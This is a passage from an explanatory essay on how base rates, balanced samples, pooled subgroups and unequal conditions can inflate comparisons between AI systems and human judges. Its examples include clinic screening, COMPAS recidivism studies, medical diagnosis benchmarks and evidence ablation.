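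The model's Brier score is 0.09 in the first clinic and 0.25 in the second, an average of 0.17. Across both clinics, 30% of patients are ill, and predicting a 30% chance of illness for every patient scores 0.21. The model's skill against that baseline is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or 19%.

The model's AUC looks even better, at 0.74, although it is exactly 0.5 within each clinic. The 600 ill patients and 1,400 healthy ones form 840,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. In 450,000 pairs, the ill patient comes from the 50% clinic and the healthy one from the 10% clinic, so the model ranks them correctly. In 50,000 pairs the clinics are reversed, so the model ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 340,000 pairs, both patients come from the same clinic and get the same probability, so each pair counts as half correct. The AUC is therefore (450,000 + 170,000)/840,000, or 0.74.

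We can send the expert from the screening example to both clinics, still with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%:

| Judge | Brier score | Skill against 30% for everyone | Skill against each clinic's rate | AUC, clinics pooled | AUC within each clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows only the clinic | 0.170 | 19% | 0% | 0.738 | 0.5 |
| Expert, answering "yes" (100%) or "no" (0%) | 0.195 | 7% | −15% | 0.775 | 0.775 |
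| Same expert, with answers restated as probabilities for each clinic | 0.124 | 41% | 27% | 0.861 | 0.775 |

The model cannot tell apart any two patients from the same clinic, but it has a better Brier score than the expert who answers "yes" or "no", and its pooled AUC is almost as high. Someone who saw only those two columns might conclude that it recognizes the disease about as well as the expert.

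Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, found the same effect in weather forecasting. Hamill had earlier published a score for five-day wind forecasts that looked better than experience suggested. To show how this could happen, Hamill and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands, one warmer than the other, where nobody can predict the weather beyond knowing each island's climate. They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures on each island and drew forecasts at random from that island's climate. The event to predict was a temperature above zero.

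The forecasts should have had no skill, but the pooled scores showed some, and showed more as the islands' climates moved apart. If the islands' average temperatures are two standard deviations apart, with zero halfway between, knowing only each island's climate produces a Brier skill score of about 46%. At four standard deviations, the score is about 91%. Almost any forecast then looks excellent, so it is hard to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

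Pooling also inflates the score of an expert with real skill. In the last row of the table, the expert's AUC rises from 0.775 to 0.861 because the probabilities now reflect the difference between the clinics, not because the expert examined anyone more closely. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each group separately where the base rates differ, or at least using each group's own rate as the baseline, as in the fourth column.

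This problem can occur in a medical test set that pools data from several hospitals, or in a forecasting test that mixes questions about elections with questions about wars.

### The case for using base rates

Using base rates is a strength, though all this may seem to treat it as cheating. Good forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened, and many of the clinicians in the older studies would have made fewer mistakes if they had done the same. A system that gets the base rates right where experts get them wrong is, in one ordinary sense, a better judge.

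Scoring a system against a baseline does not discourage it from using base rates. The best judge in the two-clinic table both uses each clinic's rate and examines each patient, and still has a skill of 27% against the clinics' own rates. The baseline only prevents developers from treating the part of the score that anyone could get from the rates as proof that the system reads the evidence.

Finding the right base rate can itself take skill. A forecaster asked whether a particular government will fall by December isn't given a table of rates, and deciding which past governments are comparable may be most of the work. If an evaluator calculates the rate afterwards from the test's own answers, the baseline uses information that no forecaster had. Hamill and Juras say that base rates should ideally come from independent data, though forecasters commonly take them from the sample they are scoring.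 For questions about the future, the fair baseline uses only what someone could have known when answering, including any market price supplied in the prompt.

A deeper difficulty is that a single case has no unique base rate. In the original screening example, 10% of all patients have the condition, as do 34% of those to whom the expert says "yes". Both figures are base rates, but the 34% already includes everything the expert learned from the examination. If we narrow the group to people who match the patient in every relevant way, its base rate accounts for all the evidence, and none is left to read separately. Philosophers call this problem of choosing a group the reference-class problem.

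Meehl's "cookbook" had this problem in practice. It was to be a set of standard personality descriptions, one for each type of MMPI profile, that a clerk could look up. With perfect data on millions of patients, it could have had a separate entry for every possible profile, and looking up the entry would have fully interpreted the profile. Charles Halbower, who compiled such a cookbook for a doctoral thesis, limited it to four types.

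Narrow groups also contain few cases. A rate of 10% among 1,000 patients is fairly precise, but if three of the eight patients who closely resemble someone are ill, the true rate could easily be anything from 10% to 75%. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticizes a review of the subject for paying too little attention to how precision interacts with the choice of reference class, and to the difference between allowing people to adopt a base rate as their probability and requiring them to. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) goes further, arguing that the base-rate fallacy depends on experiments that label each piece of information as either a base rate or a fact about the individual, and may not be defined at all outside them.

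That seems too strong for an AI evaluation, where evaluators can decide in advance what counts as prior knowledge and what counts as evidence, based on the claim they are testing. If a company says its system reads X-rays, a patient's age is prior knowledge. If the company says the system reviews whole medical records, the age is part of the evidence, and a system that uses it is doing some of what the company promised. The model that knew only the clinic has a skill of 19% or zero, depending on this choice, and both numbers are correct.

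The hurricane centre also had to choose what to count as prior knowledge. Its CLIPER5 baseline uses the current storm's motion, which another evaluator could reasonably call evidence about the individual case. The centre publishes what the baseline includes, so readers who would have chosen differently can still tell what a skill of 72% means.

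## Remove differences in base rates from the test

Baselines show how much of a score prior knowledge could explain. An evaluator can also choose the cases so that knowing the base rate doesn't help. The simplest way is to use equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

In the screening example, that means keeping all 100 people with the condition and drawing 100 of the other 900 at random. The expert answers "yes" for 70% of ill people and 15% of healthy ones. On this sample, as in a clinic where half the patients are ill, the expert is right 77.5% of the time and always answering "no" is right 50% of the time. The expert was 6.5 percentage points behind in the full population and is now 27.5 points ahead, although the expert judges each person the same way as before. Similarly, on equal numbers of tornado and tornado-free periods, Finley's tornado forecasts would have been right about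 76% of the time, and always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 50% of the time.

### Ability and caution

Signal detection theory explains how the same expert can lose one comparison and win the other. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study people such as radar operators, who had to pick out faint signals from noise. In this theory, each case gives the judge an impression that can be weak or strong, such as how ill a patient looks. Ill patients look worse than healthy ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge answers "yes" whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold.

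The judge's ability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression left by ill patients and the average left by healthy ones, in standard deviations. The theory also calls it "sensitivity", which is easy to confuse with the share of ill patients who get a "yes". A judge who cannot tell the groups apart has a d′ of zero. The threshold reflects how cautious the judge is, and a judge can move it without getting any better at examining patients.

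If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, two percentages are enough to calculate d′:

d′ = z(share of ill patients who get a "yes") − z(share of healthy patients who get a "yes")

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the expert, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(15%) is −1.04, which gives a d′ of 1.56.

The threshold that makes the fewest mistakes depends on the base rate. Measured in standard deviations above the average healthy patient, it is

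best threshold = d′/2 + ln(healthy patients ÷ ill patients)/d′

When half the patients are ill, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 0.78, halfway between the two averages. When one in ten is ill, the best threshold rises to 0.78 + 2.20/1.56, or 2.19. The expert's threshold is 1.04, which would be about right if 40% of the patients were ill.

Suppose the expert raises the threshold to 2.19. The expert now answers "yes" for only 27 of the 100 ill patients, but also for only 13 of the 900 healthy ones. That makes 86 mistakes in 1,000, for an accuracy of 91.4%, which beats the 90% of always answering "no". The expert's d′ is still 1.56. (Restating the expert's two answers as probabilities could not do better than 90%, because a plain "yes" hides how ill each patient looked.)

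A system with the same ability as an expert could therefore beat the expert by eight points in this population just by using a stricter threshold. The expert may also have had good reason to be lenient. At this base rate, a threshold of 1.04 is right if missing a case is about six times as bad as a false alarm. By the standard discussed earlier, which allows nine false alarms for each case found, the lenient expert's net gain was 55 cases, compared with about 25 for the stricter and more accurate expert.

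These calculations are correct only if the bell curves have the same width, and often they don't. If ill patients vary more than healthy ones, the same judge will appear to have a different d′ at each threshold. An evaluator can check for this by asking judges how confident they are in each answer and calculating d′ at several confidence thresholds.

### What balancing leaves in the test

Balancing the outcomes overall does not guarantee that they are balanced within each subgroup. In the two-clinic example, where 10% of patients are ill in one clinic and 50% in the other, an evaluator could draw 600 healthy patients at random to balance the 600 ill ones. A model given only the clinic would answer "healthy" for everyone from the first and "ill" for everyone from the second. It would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the expert. The clinics' base rates would therefore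 still help a great deal, even though the overall base rate would not.

Balancing can also penalize a judge for bringing a sensible base rate from outside the test. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as the claim that a certain drug raises a certain gene's activity in a line of cancer cells. A model sees the results of up to 16 other experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The source data were unbalanced, so the researchers selected hypotheses so that half were true in each of three fields. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

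OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, largely because their probabilities were too low. If most drugs don't affect most genes, starting with a low probability is reasonable in a laboratory but worsens the score on this test. The models may instead have simply been bad at stating probabilities. When Igoe and colleagues told models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly but the models ranked the hypotheses less well. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that stating the base rate in the prompt will correct for it without affecting the ranking.

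### Matched cases

An evaluator can remove differences in base rates between subgroups by pairing each positive case with a negative one that is similar on the obvious variables. Pairing ill and healthy patients from the same clinic gives 600 pairs. The model that uses only the clinic falls to 50%, and the expert stays at 77.5%. However, this pairing leaves 800 healthy patients out of the test, and each further variable makes matches harder to find.

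Research on guessing people's politics from their faces shows that it matters which variables are matched. In 2021 the psychologist Michal Kosinski applied a facial recognition algorithm to profile photographs of more than a million people. Given one liberal and one conservative, it correctly identified which was which 72% of the time. Age, gender and ethnicity all predict politics, but accuracy was still 69% when the two people were alike on all three. Earlier studies had put human accuracy at about 55%.

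People choose their own profile photographs, however, and matching on demographics doesn't control for pose, expression or grooming. In a study published in 2024, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang therefore photographed 591 people in a laboratory under standard conditions. They also adjusted each person's score on a political scale to remove what age, gender and ethnicity could predict. The algorithm's guesses correlated 0.22 with the adjusted scores, and human raters' guesses correlated 0.21. When the algorithm could use demographics too, its correlation rose to 0.31. Comparing that 0.31 with the raters' 0.21 would have made the algorithm look clearly better than the raters, though nearly all of the difference was due to demographics.

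Whether 0.31 or 0.22 is the right number depends on the claim. Age is informative about politics, and matching on age discards that information. Matching can have worse results in medicine. If an evaluator pairs patients who have an infection with healthy people of the same body temperature, the AI gets no credit for noticing a fever. Matching is appropriate for variables that the evaluator declared to be prior knowledge before the test, but it makes the test unfair if it removes evidence about the case.

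### Choosing between two cases

In a forced-choice test, the judge sees two cases, knows that exactly one is positive, and must pick it. Caution has no effect because the judge cannot say "no" to both. Over all such pairs, the share of correct choices equals the AUC.

Forced choice is also easier than judging one case at a time. With a d′ of 1.56 and bell curves of equal width, the expert would pick the ill patient in about 87% of pairs, compared with 77.5% accuracy on single cases in the balanced set. A system that picked correctly in 80% of pairs might look better than an expert who scored 77.5% on single cases, but its d′ would be 1.19, lower than the expert's 1.56.

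The order of the options can act as a base rate of its own. If the right answer comes first in 60% of pairs, always picking the first one scores 60%. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six AI models propose experiments that followed up on recent papers and rank their own proposals. The models' first choices matched the experiment that AI auditors valued most more often than a random pick would. But Kanke could not show that they were any better than always choosing whichever experiment the model had written first. (The order may reflect some judgment here, since the models might write down their best idea first.)

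*TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, uses forced choice to test whether models can judge AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred. It sees each pair in both orders, and the evaluators average its probabilities. This is sensible because swapping the order moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

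The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, judged about 60% of the pairs correctly. The other 18 scored between 41% and 59%, all within the range that guessing could produce. Other researchers' scores agreed with the recorded preference in an estimated 77% of the pairs.

Even the 60% could be partly luck. Someone who flipped a coin for 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 independent coin-flippers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which is hard to explain by luck alone, although the rise involves the same few pairs. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so being right about one proposal can produce several correct answers. Removing the four proposals that appear most often leaves 52 pairs, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. This cuts the gap from 17 percentage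 points to 8.

Most of the benchmark's pairs join proposals that answer different questions, but 18 pairs join two answers to the same question, and are therefore matched on topic:

| Judge | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) | Same question, with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
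| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

(The first column averages over versions with the question shown and hidden, and the second covers only versions with it shown.) The leading models did well only when the topics differed. We would expect this if they knew which topics safety researchers like but could not tell a good proposal from a bad one on the same topic.

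Baig and colleagues instead suggest that the models put too much weight on how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question supports this explanation, since it raised five models' scores on the matched pairs by an average of 17 points, but only to about chance. There were only 18 pairs, so both explanations remain open.

Anthropic measures the quality of the recorded preferences by how often other researchers agree with them, so a model with better judgment than the researchers could lose points for disagreeing. The human figure of 77% also applies only to pairs about which someone felt strongly. Before the discussions, and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with each other about proposals for the same question just 53% of the time. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about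 ten minutes on each proposal.

### Reweighting to several base rates

An evaluator who has already run a test on an unbalanced sample need not run it again. Accuracy at any base rate is the base rate times the judge's sensitivity, plus the rest times the specificity, so the evaluator can recalculate it for as many populations as the system might meet:

| Share of patients who are ill | Expert, threshold unchanged | Same expert, best threshold for each row | Always the more common answer |
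|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.9% | 99.0% | 99% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 91.4% | 90% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 70% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 78.2% | 50% |

When one patient in a hundred is ill, even a skilled expert can hardly be more accurate than someone who always answers "no", whatever threshold the expert uses. If a system is more accurate than doctors only in the top rows of such a table, where few patients are ill, a difference in how readily they answer "yes" would explain it. An advantage that persists when half the patients are ill is harder to dismiss, because the expert's accuracy there is nearly the same at both thresholds.

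The recalculation makes the score less precise, because our screening sample contains only 100 ill patients and at a base rate of 50% they account for half the score. The margin of error on the expert's 77.5% is about 4.6 points either way. If the evaluator had recruited 500 ill and 500 healthy patients instead, it would be about 2.5 points.

Reweighting also assumes that the patients stay the same. Hospitals with many cases of a disease often see more advanced ones, which are easier to recognize, so the expert's sensitivity might be higher there. Human judges who learned that half their patients were ill would also probably change their thresholds, and recalculating their old answers can't reproduce that change.

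Results from a balanced test can mislead people about how a system will perform in use. On the balanced set, 82% of the patients who get a "yes" from the expert are ill, compared with 34% in the screening programme. A company could truthfully advertise the 82%, and a clinic that bought the system because of that figure would find that about two out of three alarms were false. Balanced tests are useful for comparing the abilities of judges, but a clinic also needs results at its own base rate.

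### Cases chosen because they are rare

Some collections have unusual base rates that nobody designed. Medical journals publish case reports that will teach their readers something, so the reports greatly over-represent rare diseases and odd forms of common ones. They are convenient for testing AI because each includes a detailed history and a confirmed diagnosis. Microsoft used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test the diagnostic tool it first described in 2025.

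Suppose a set of symptoms comes from a common disease in 95 of 100 patients and from a rare one in the other 5, and a journal is 100 times as likely to publish a case of the rare disease. Among published cases with these symptoms, the odds of the rare disease are 5/95 × 100, or about 5.3 to 1. Publication works like evidence for the rare disease with a likelihood ratio of 100.

| Rule for these symptoms | Correct on published cases | Correct in general practice |
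|---|---|---|
| Always name the rare disease | 84% | 5% |
| Always name the common disease | 16% | 95% |

Neither rule distinguishes between patients who have the same symptoms. A language model that has read thousands of case reports could easily have learned the first rule, even without seeing the test cases, while a general practitioner has spent years learning the second.

A tendency to guess rare diseases could not produce a high score alone, because there are thousands of diseases to choose from. It could still narrow the list of candidates considerably, and would help the model more than a generalist. Balancing doesn't help much here because there are more than two possible outcomes. A better control is to match each published case with a patient who had the same main complaint but turned out to have a common condition. Journals seldom publish such cases, so the evaluator would have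 to find them in hospital records.

The evaluator could instead test the system on every patient who arrives with the complaint over some period. The test would then have the hospital's base rates, and a system that always suspected the rare disease would be wrong 95 times in 100. But rare cases would again be scarce. Because only 5 patients in 100 have the rare disease, the evaluator would need records for about 2,000 patients to include 100 who have it.

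## Give the human judges the same information and the same odds

Even with well-chosen cases, a system can outperform human judges because they didn't know how common the outcome was or lacked reference books that the system could consult. Such disadvantages can matter a lot. For example, two teams studying crime prediction compared members of the public with the same software and came to opposite conclusions.

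### Lay people against court software

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions covered little more than age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the participants' pooled answers were right for 67% of defendants. COMPAS, which uses 137 pieces of information about each person, was right for 65.2%.

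In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and other specialists in risk assessment argued that the experiment gave lay people an "edge" in two ways. Dressel and Farid had picked out facts known to predict reoffending, and told participants after every answer whether it was right. A judge has to find the relevant facts in a long file and rarely learns how a decision turned out.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these conditions mattered. In the study, 645 people on Mechanical Turk made 32,250 predictions, using four sets of cases with different base rates. Only some participants learned the outcome after each prediction. In two of the sets, some participants read a short description of each person, while others read one with ten more risk factors, such as employment and drinking.

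Two of the sets came from the Broward County data. In one, reoffending meant any new arrest, and 48% of defendants reoffended. In the other, it meant only an arrest for a violent crime, and 11% did.

| Judge | Accuracy where 48% reoffended | Accuracy where 11% reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback (last 10 of 50 cases) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
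| Lin and colleagues' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |
| Always "will not reoffend" | 52% | 89% |

The first column repeats Dressel and Farid's result, with people and software performing about equally well. In the second column, people without feedback made about 400 mistakes per 1,000 predictions. Only about 110 of every 1,000 defendants reoffended, so at least 290 of those mistakes were false alarms. The participants overestimated the risk even though Lin and colleagues had told them the base rate explicitly and repeatedly.

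Participants who saw the outcomes became less likely to predict an arrest as they went along. In signal detection terms, they seem to have moved to a stricter threshold. That shift closed 23 points of COMPAS's 29-point lead. Always answering "will not reoffend" would have done as well as COMPAS, so the lead is not evidence that COMPAS distinguished between defendants.

### An advantage that base rates cannot explain

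Lin and colleagues also checked how well each judge ranked people by risk. They measured what share of eventual reoffenders were in the half of the list the judge considered riskier. Like AUC, this measure depends only on the order, so overestimating everyone's risk equally doesn't lower a judge's score. A random order would put 50% of the reoffenders in the riskier half.

For this test they used the other two sets of cases, which came with scores from a checklist called the LSI-R. These are the results for people who read the richer descriptions and got no feedback:

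| Judge | Reoffenders in top half, base rate 9% | Reoffenders in top half, base rate 29% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Lin and colleagues' own statistical model | 80% | 66% |

With the short descriptions, people ranked the cases about as well as the model. The ten extra facts improved the model's ranking but made little difference to people's, so the model's advantage over them comes from facts about the individual.

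It would not have shown up in the accuracy figures, because the best yes-or-no answer is almost always "no", as in the screening example. The model's accuracy barely changed when it received the extra facts.

Neither comparison in the table is perfectly even. The model used the same facts as the participants, but it had also learned from the outcomes of everyone else in the data, while these participants saw no outcomes. The LSI-R is an existing checklist that nobody had fitted to these cases, which makes its 74% more convincing, but its scores contain finer distinctions than the "low", "medium" and "high" descriptions the participants read.

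The same study therefore found one lead that came largely from base rates and another that came from the case evidence. Lin and colleagues could tell them apart because they varied the conditions under which people worked. AI evaluators are seldom this careful. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often call their models "super-human" based on such comparisons.

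### State the base rate and let people practise

The first step is to tell people the base rate, though this may improve their answers very little. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave participants a problem with the same numbers as the cab problem but a signal in place of the witness, so the correct answer after a positive signal was again 41%. They faced the problem 200 times and saw the true outcome after each round. Their average answer was 64% in the first round and still 54% in the last.

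Another group received neither the base rate nor the signal's accuracy and had to learn from outcomes alone. After 200 rounds their average answer was 46%, closer to the truth than the answer of people who had known the base rate from the start.

The people with the numbers seem to have trusted their first answer too much to learn from the outcomes that followed. In one version of the experiment, participants could lock in their answer at any point and stop watching the outcomes. About half of those with the numbers watched more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without them. Two simple changes helped. The final average fell to 43% when the experimenters told people after the first round that their answer was wrong, and to 44% when they instead showed a running table of past outcomes.

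The way a problem presents the odds also affects people's answers. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave base-rate problems to university students in Nairobi. When the problem used probabilities, 11% of answers were within five percentage points of the correct one. When it used counts, such as "10 out of every 1,000 women", and included a diagram, 26% were.

An evaluator could combine these findings by stating the base rate as a count, then giving people practice cases with outcomes and a running tally. The practice cases should have the same base rate as the test but not appear in it. Holsinger and colleagues complained that Dressel and Farid's participants were learning during the test, and suggested testing them afterwards on new cases without feedback. Meehl also required that formulas be tested on new cases.

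People probably learn from practice how common an outcome is much faster than they learn which facts matter. In the Broward County cases, feedback raised accuracy by 23 points when 11% reoffended and by only two points when 48% did. Goldberg's psychologists, whose patients were also split almost evenly, were still less accurate than the formula after 4,000 practice judgments.

This preparation is essential if the claim is that a system gets more information from each case than people do, because any remaining lead is then much harder to attribute to the judges' ignorance of the base rate. A claim that the system would also beat people in other populations requires a separate round of practice at each base rate. When Esponda and colleagues changed the numbers at the end of their experiment, participants who had learned from 200 rounds of outcomes carried over only part of what they had learned.

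### Match the information and the tools

The human judges and the system should see the same material about each case, but the amount of material matters too. Whoever chooses the facts for a short description has already done part of the reading. Lin and colleagues' short descriptions tested little more than how well people combined a few facts that researchers already knew to be important. If a company claims that its system reads whole records, the human judges need whole records too, including the irrelevant pages. Even the study's richer descriptions contained only relevant facts, and Lin and colleagues hoped that later studies would add distracting ones.

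AI studies often give the human judges and the AI system the same case material but not the same tools. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compared an AI system with nine doctors on 110 patients with rare diseases. Both had the same patient records, but the system could retrieve medical knowledge while the doctors could not consult any references. Doctors who see a rare disease once in a career would normally look it up, so some of the system's advantage may come from its access to reference material.

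In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) gave doctors and AI systems a two- or three-sentence summary of each case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both the doctors and the systems then had to ask for any further history, examination findings or test results. Both sides therefore had access to the same evidence, and choosing what to ask for was part of the test. The doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly, and Microsoft's system diagnosed 80%. The system spent about $2,400 per case and the doctors spent almost $3,000, so ordering more tests doesn't explain its higher accuracy.

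But the doctors could not use search engines, and nobody told them after each case whether they had been right. Some restriction was reasonable, because the journal had published the cases and a search might have turned up the answers, but offline textbooks would have avoided that problem. The developers also held back only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases while they built the system, so they could learn from the other 248. An evaluator could let doctors practise on some of those 248, with the answers, so that they too could learn what kinds of disease the journal prefers. Textbooks and practice seem unlikely to close a gap of 60 points, but we cannot say how much they would narrow it without trying them.

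The resources that human judges should have depend on the claim being tested. To test whether a system draws more from each case than they do, an evaluator can give both sides the same references or give neither side any. To test whether it makes better decisions than doctors do in practice, the evaluator should let the doctors use whatever they normally use, including search engines and perhaps colleagues. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for a description of the resources available to human participants. This at least lets readers judge which claim a result supports.

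### Pay for accuracy

Whichever claim is being tested, the human judges need a reason to try. Dressel and Farid paid participants $1, plus a $5 bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time. The bonus worked fairly well as an incentive where 48% of the people being judged reoffended. Where only 11% did, participants could have earned it by answering "no" all 50 times.

Lin and colleagues instead based a bonus of up to $5 on the Brier score, which on average rewards people most for stating the probability they really believe. But a participant who stated 11% for every defendant in the violent-crime cases would have earned about 90% of the available points without reading anything. Paying only for points above that level would probably encourage more careful reading.

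Paying judges more is unlikely to stop them from neglecting base rates. Enke and colleagues offered some of their students a bonus worth more than a month's income for a correct answer. These students spent about 40% longer on the study's problems overall than students offered a hundredth as much, but they did not do significantly better on the base-rate problems. Paying judges well therefore rules out laziness as an explanation for a poor human score, but it cannot replace practice on cases whose outcomes they are shown.

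### Choose the right people, and the right number of them

A claim that a system outperforms experts has to be tested against experts. Neither Dressel and Farid nor Lin and colleagues tested judges or probation officers, so their results provide little direct evidence of how COMPAS compares with professionals. The participants may not all have been lay people, either. Holsinger and colleagues point out that Dressel and Farid advertised their task under the title "Predicting Crime", which may have attracted people with some training in the subject, and never asked about their backgrounds. For claims about elite forecasters, the date when the evaluator collected their forecasts also matters, as discussed later for superforecasters.

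Lay people are still useful as an additional baseline. If they do as well as an AI system after learning the base rate and practising on a few cases, the system's outperforming unprepared experts is only weak evidence that it reads cases deeply.

Whether people outperform an AI system can depend on how many people's judgments are combined into each answer. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed Dressel and Farid's data and found that individual participants were correct between 38% and 80% of the time, and 62% on average. The 67% came from majority votes among the 20 people who judged each defendant. The average individual was therefore less accurate than COMPAS and the group slightly more accurate, so writers on each side could choose the comparison they preferred.

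Pooling also did less for the quality of the probabilities than for the accuracy. Bansak treated the share of participants who predicted a new crime as the group's probability for each defendant, and got a Brier score of 0.240. Stating 48% for every defendant would have scored 0.250. A standard statistical model given the same facts scored between about 0.20 and 0.22. (As Bansak acknowledges, Dressel and Farid never presented the votes as probabilities.)

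ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, is an extreme case of the same problem. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, and report that people can solve every puzzle. But the people who attempted the puzzles solved them only 66% of the time. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* criticizes the public leaderboard for listing the human score as 100%. It estimates that the average person would have solved at most 53% of the puzzles used to rank AI systems, a score that models have since passed. A model that solved 60% would be far below the leaderboard's human score but, by that estimate, above the average person's.

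The 53% may itself understate the participants' ability. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so, as the post notes, they could earn more by skipping the hard ones.

A fair test compares one run of a model with one person, or the average of several runs with a group. Microsoft tested its system, which simulates a panel of five doctors with different roles, against doctors working alone. The simulated panel explains very little of the system's lead, because the underlying model, OpenAI's o3, was right 78.6% of the time without it. A hospital that wants to know whether the system outperforms its own diagnostic meetings would still need to test it against groups of doctors.

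### The case for an unaided baseline

Many experts work without feedback, so giving it to the human judges can seem to bias the test in their favour. Holsinger and colleagues make this argument about the courts, and Lin and colleagues agree that judges may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released on bail. A court that wants to know whether a tool would improve on its present decisions should compare the tool with judges working under their usual conditions.

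In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid disputes that people without feedback resemble real judges, arguing that judges, parole boards and probation officers build up a lot of information over the years and use it in their decisions. Dressel adds that people on Mechanical Turk may have no experience of criminal justice. A lay person without feedback may therefore be a worse judge than a professional without feedback. But professionals' experience is also incomplete, since a judge who keeps someone in jail cannot learn whether that person would have reoffended if released.

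The realistic baseline also depends on the profession. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, so an unaided baseline would be unrealistic for them.

Even where experts do work unaided, beating them supports only the claim about present decisions. The comparison also leaves out cheaper ways to improve those decisions. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' risk estimates and regularly send the judges the actual outcomes, which might correct a tendency to predict too many new crimes.

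Evaluators should therefore test people both with and without help when possible. In the violent-crime cases, COMPAS led people without feedback by 29 points and people with feedback by 6. A court that saw only the first number might buy software to fix a problem that it could largely have fixed by giving its judges regular reports. However, Lin and colleagues expect that improving how well judges rank defendants by risk would be harder, so a court deciding whom to supervise most closely might still have good reason to use a tool.

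## Withhold the evidence and measure what the score loses

A system could win a fair comparison with human judges whether or not it relies on the case evidence. To find out if it does, an evaluator can test it once with the evidence and once without, a method researchers call evidence ablation. Unlike a baseline such as the contract lookup, which shows how well a simple rule does without the evidence, ablation shows how well this particular system does.

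### Running the test

The evaluator first runs the system on every case as usual and records the answers. The second run uses the same cases, instructions and scoring, but leaves out whatever the evaluator has declared to be case evidence, such as the X-ray. The system may be right on a case both times, only with the evidence, only without it, or neither time. What the score loses is then

difference = share right only with the evidence − share right only without it

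Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, a system is right both times on 600, only with the evidence on 150, only without it on 50, and neither time on 200. Its accuracy is 75% with the evidence and 65% without, a difference of 10 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) ÷ 1,000)

or 2.7 points either way. If the two runs had used two separate sets of 1,000 cases, the margin would have been 4.0 points, because one set might happen to be easier. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, a 2026 study of a Spanish medical exam, compares image conditions with McNemar's exact test, which considers only the questions where the two runs disagree. Here it would ask how often 200 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 150 to 50, and the answer is almost never.

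Evaluators should report how many questions the system answers correctly only with the evidence and how many only without it, as well as the difference in score. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, the model Hulu-Med 14B answered 8.7% of questions correctly only with the image and 9.7% only without it. Its score was one point lower with the images, but the result changed on more than 18% of the questions. Some of those changes may be variation between runs.

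The score must also be sensitive to the evidence. In the original screening example, withholding the examination from the expert who states probabilities would leave accuracy unchanged but worsen the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.090. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that a skilled expert ignores the examination.

When the evidence has several parts, the evaluator can remove them one at a time. *ModaLens* (2026) did this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images and the written reports that go with them:

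| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Report and image | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| Report only | 91.3% | 92.7% |
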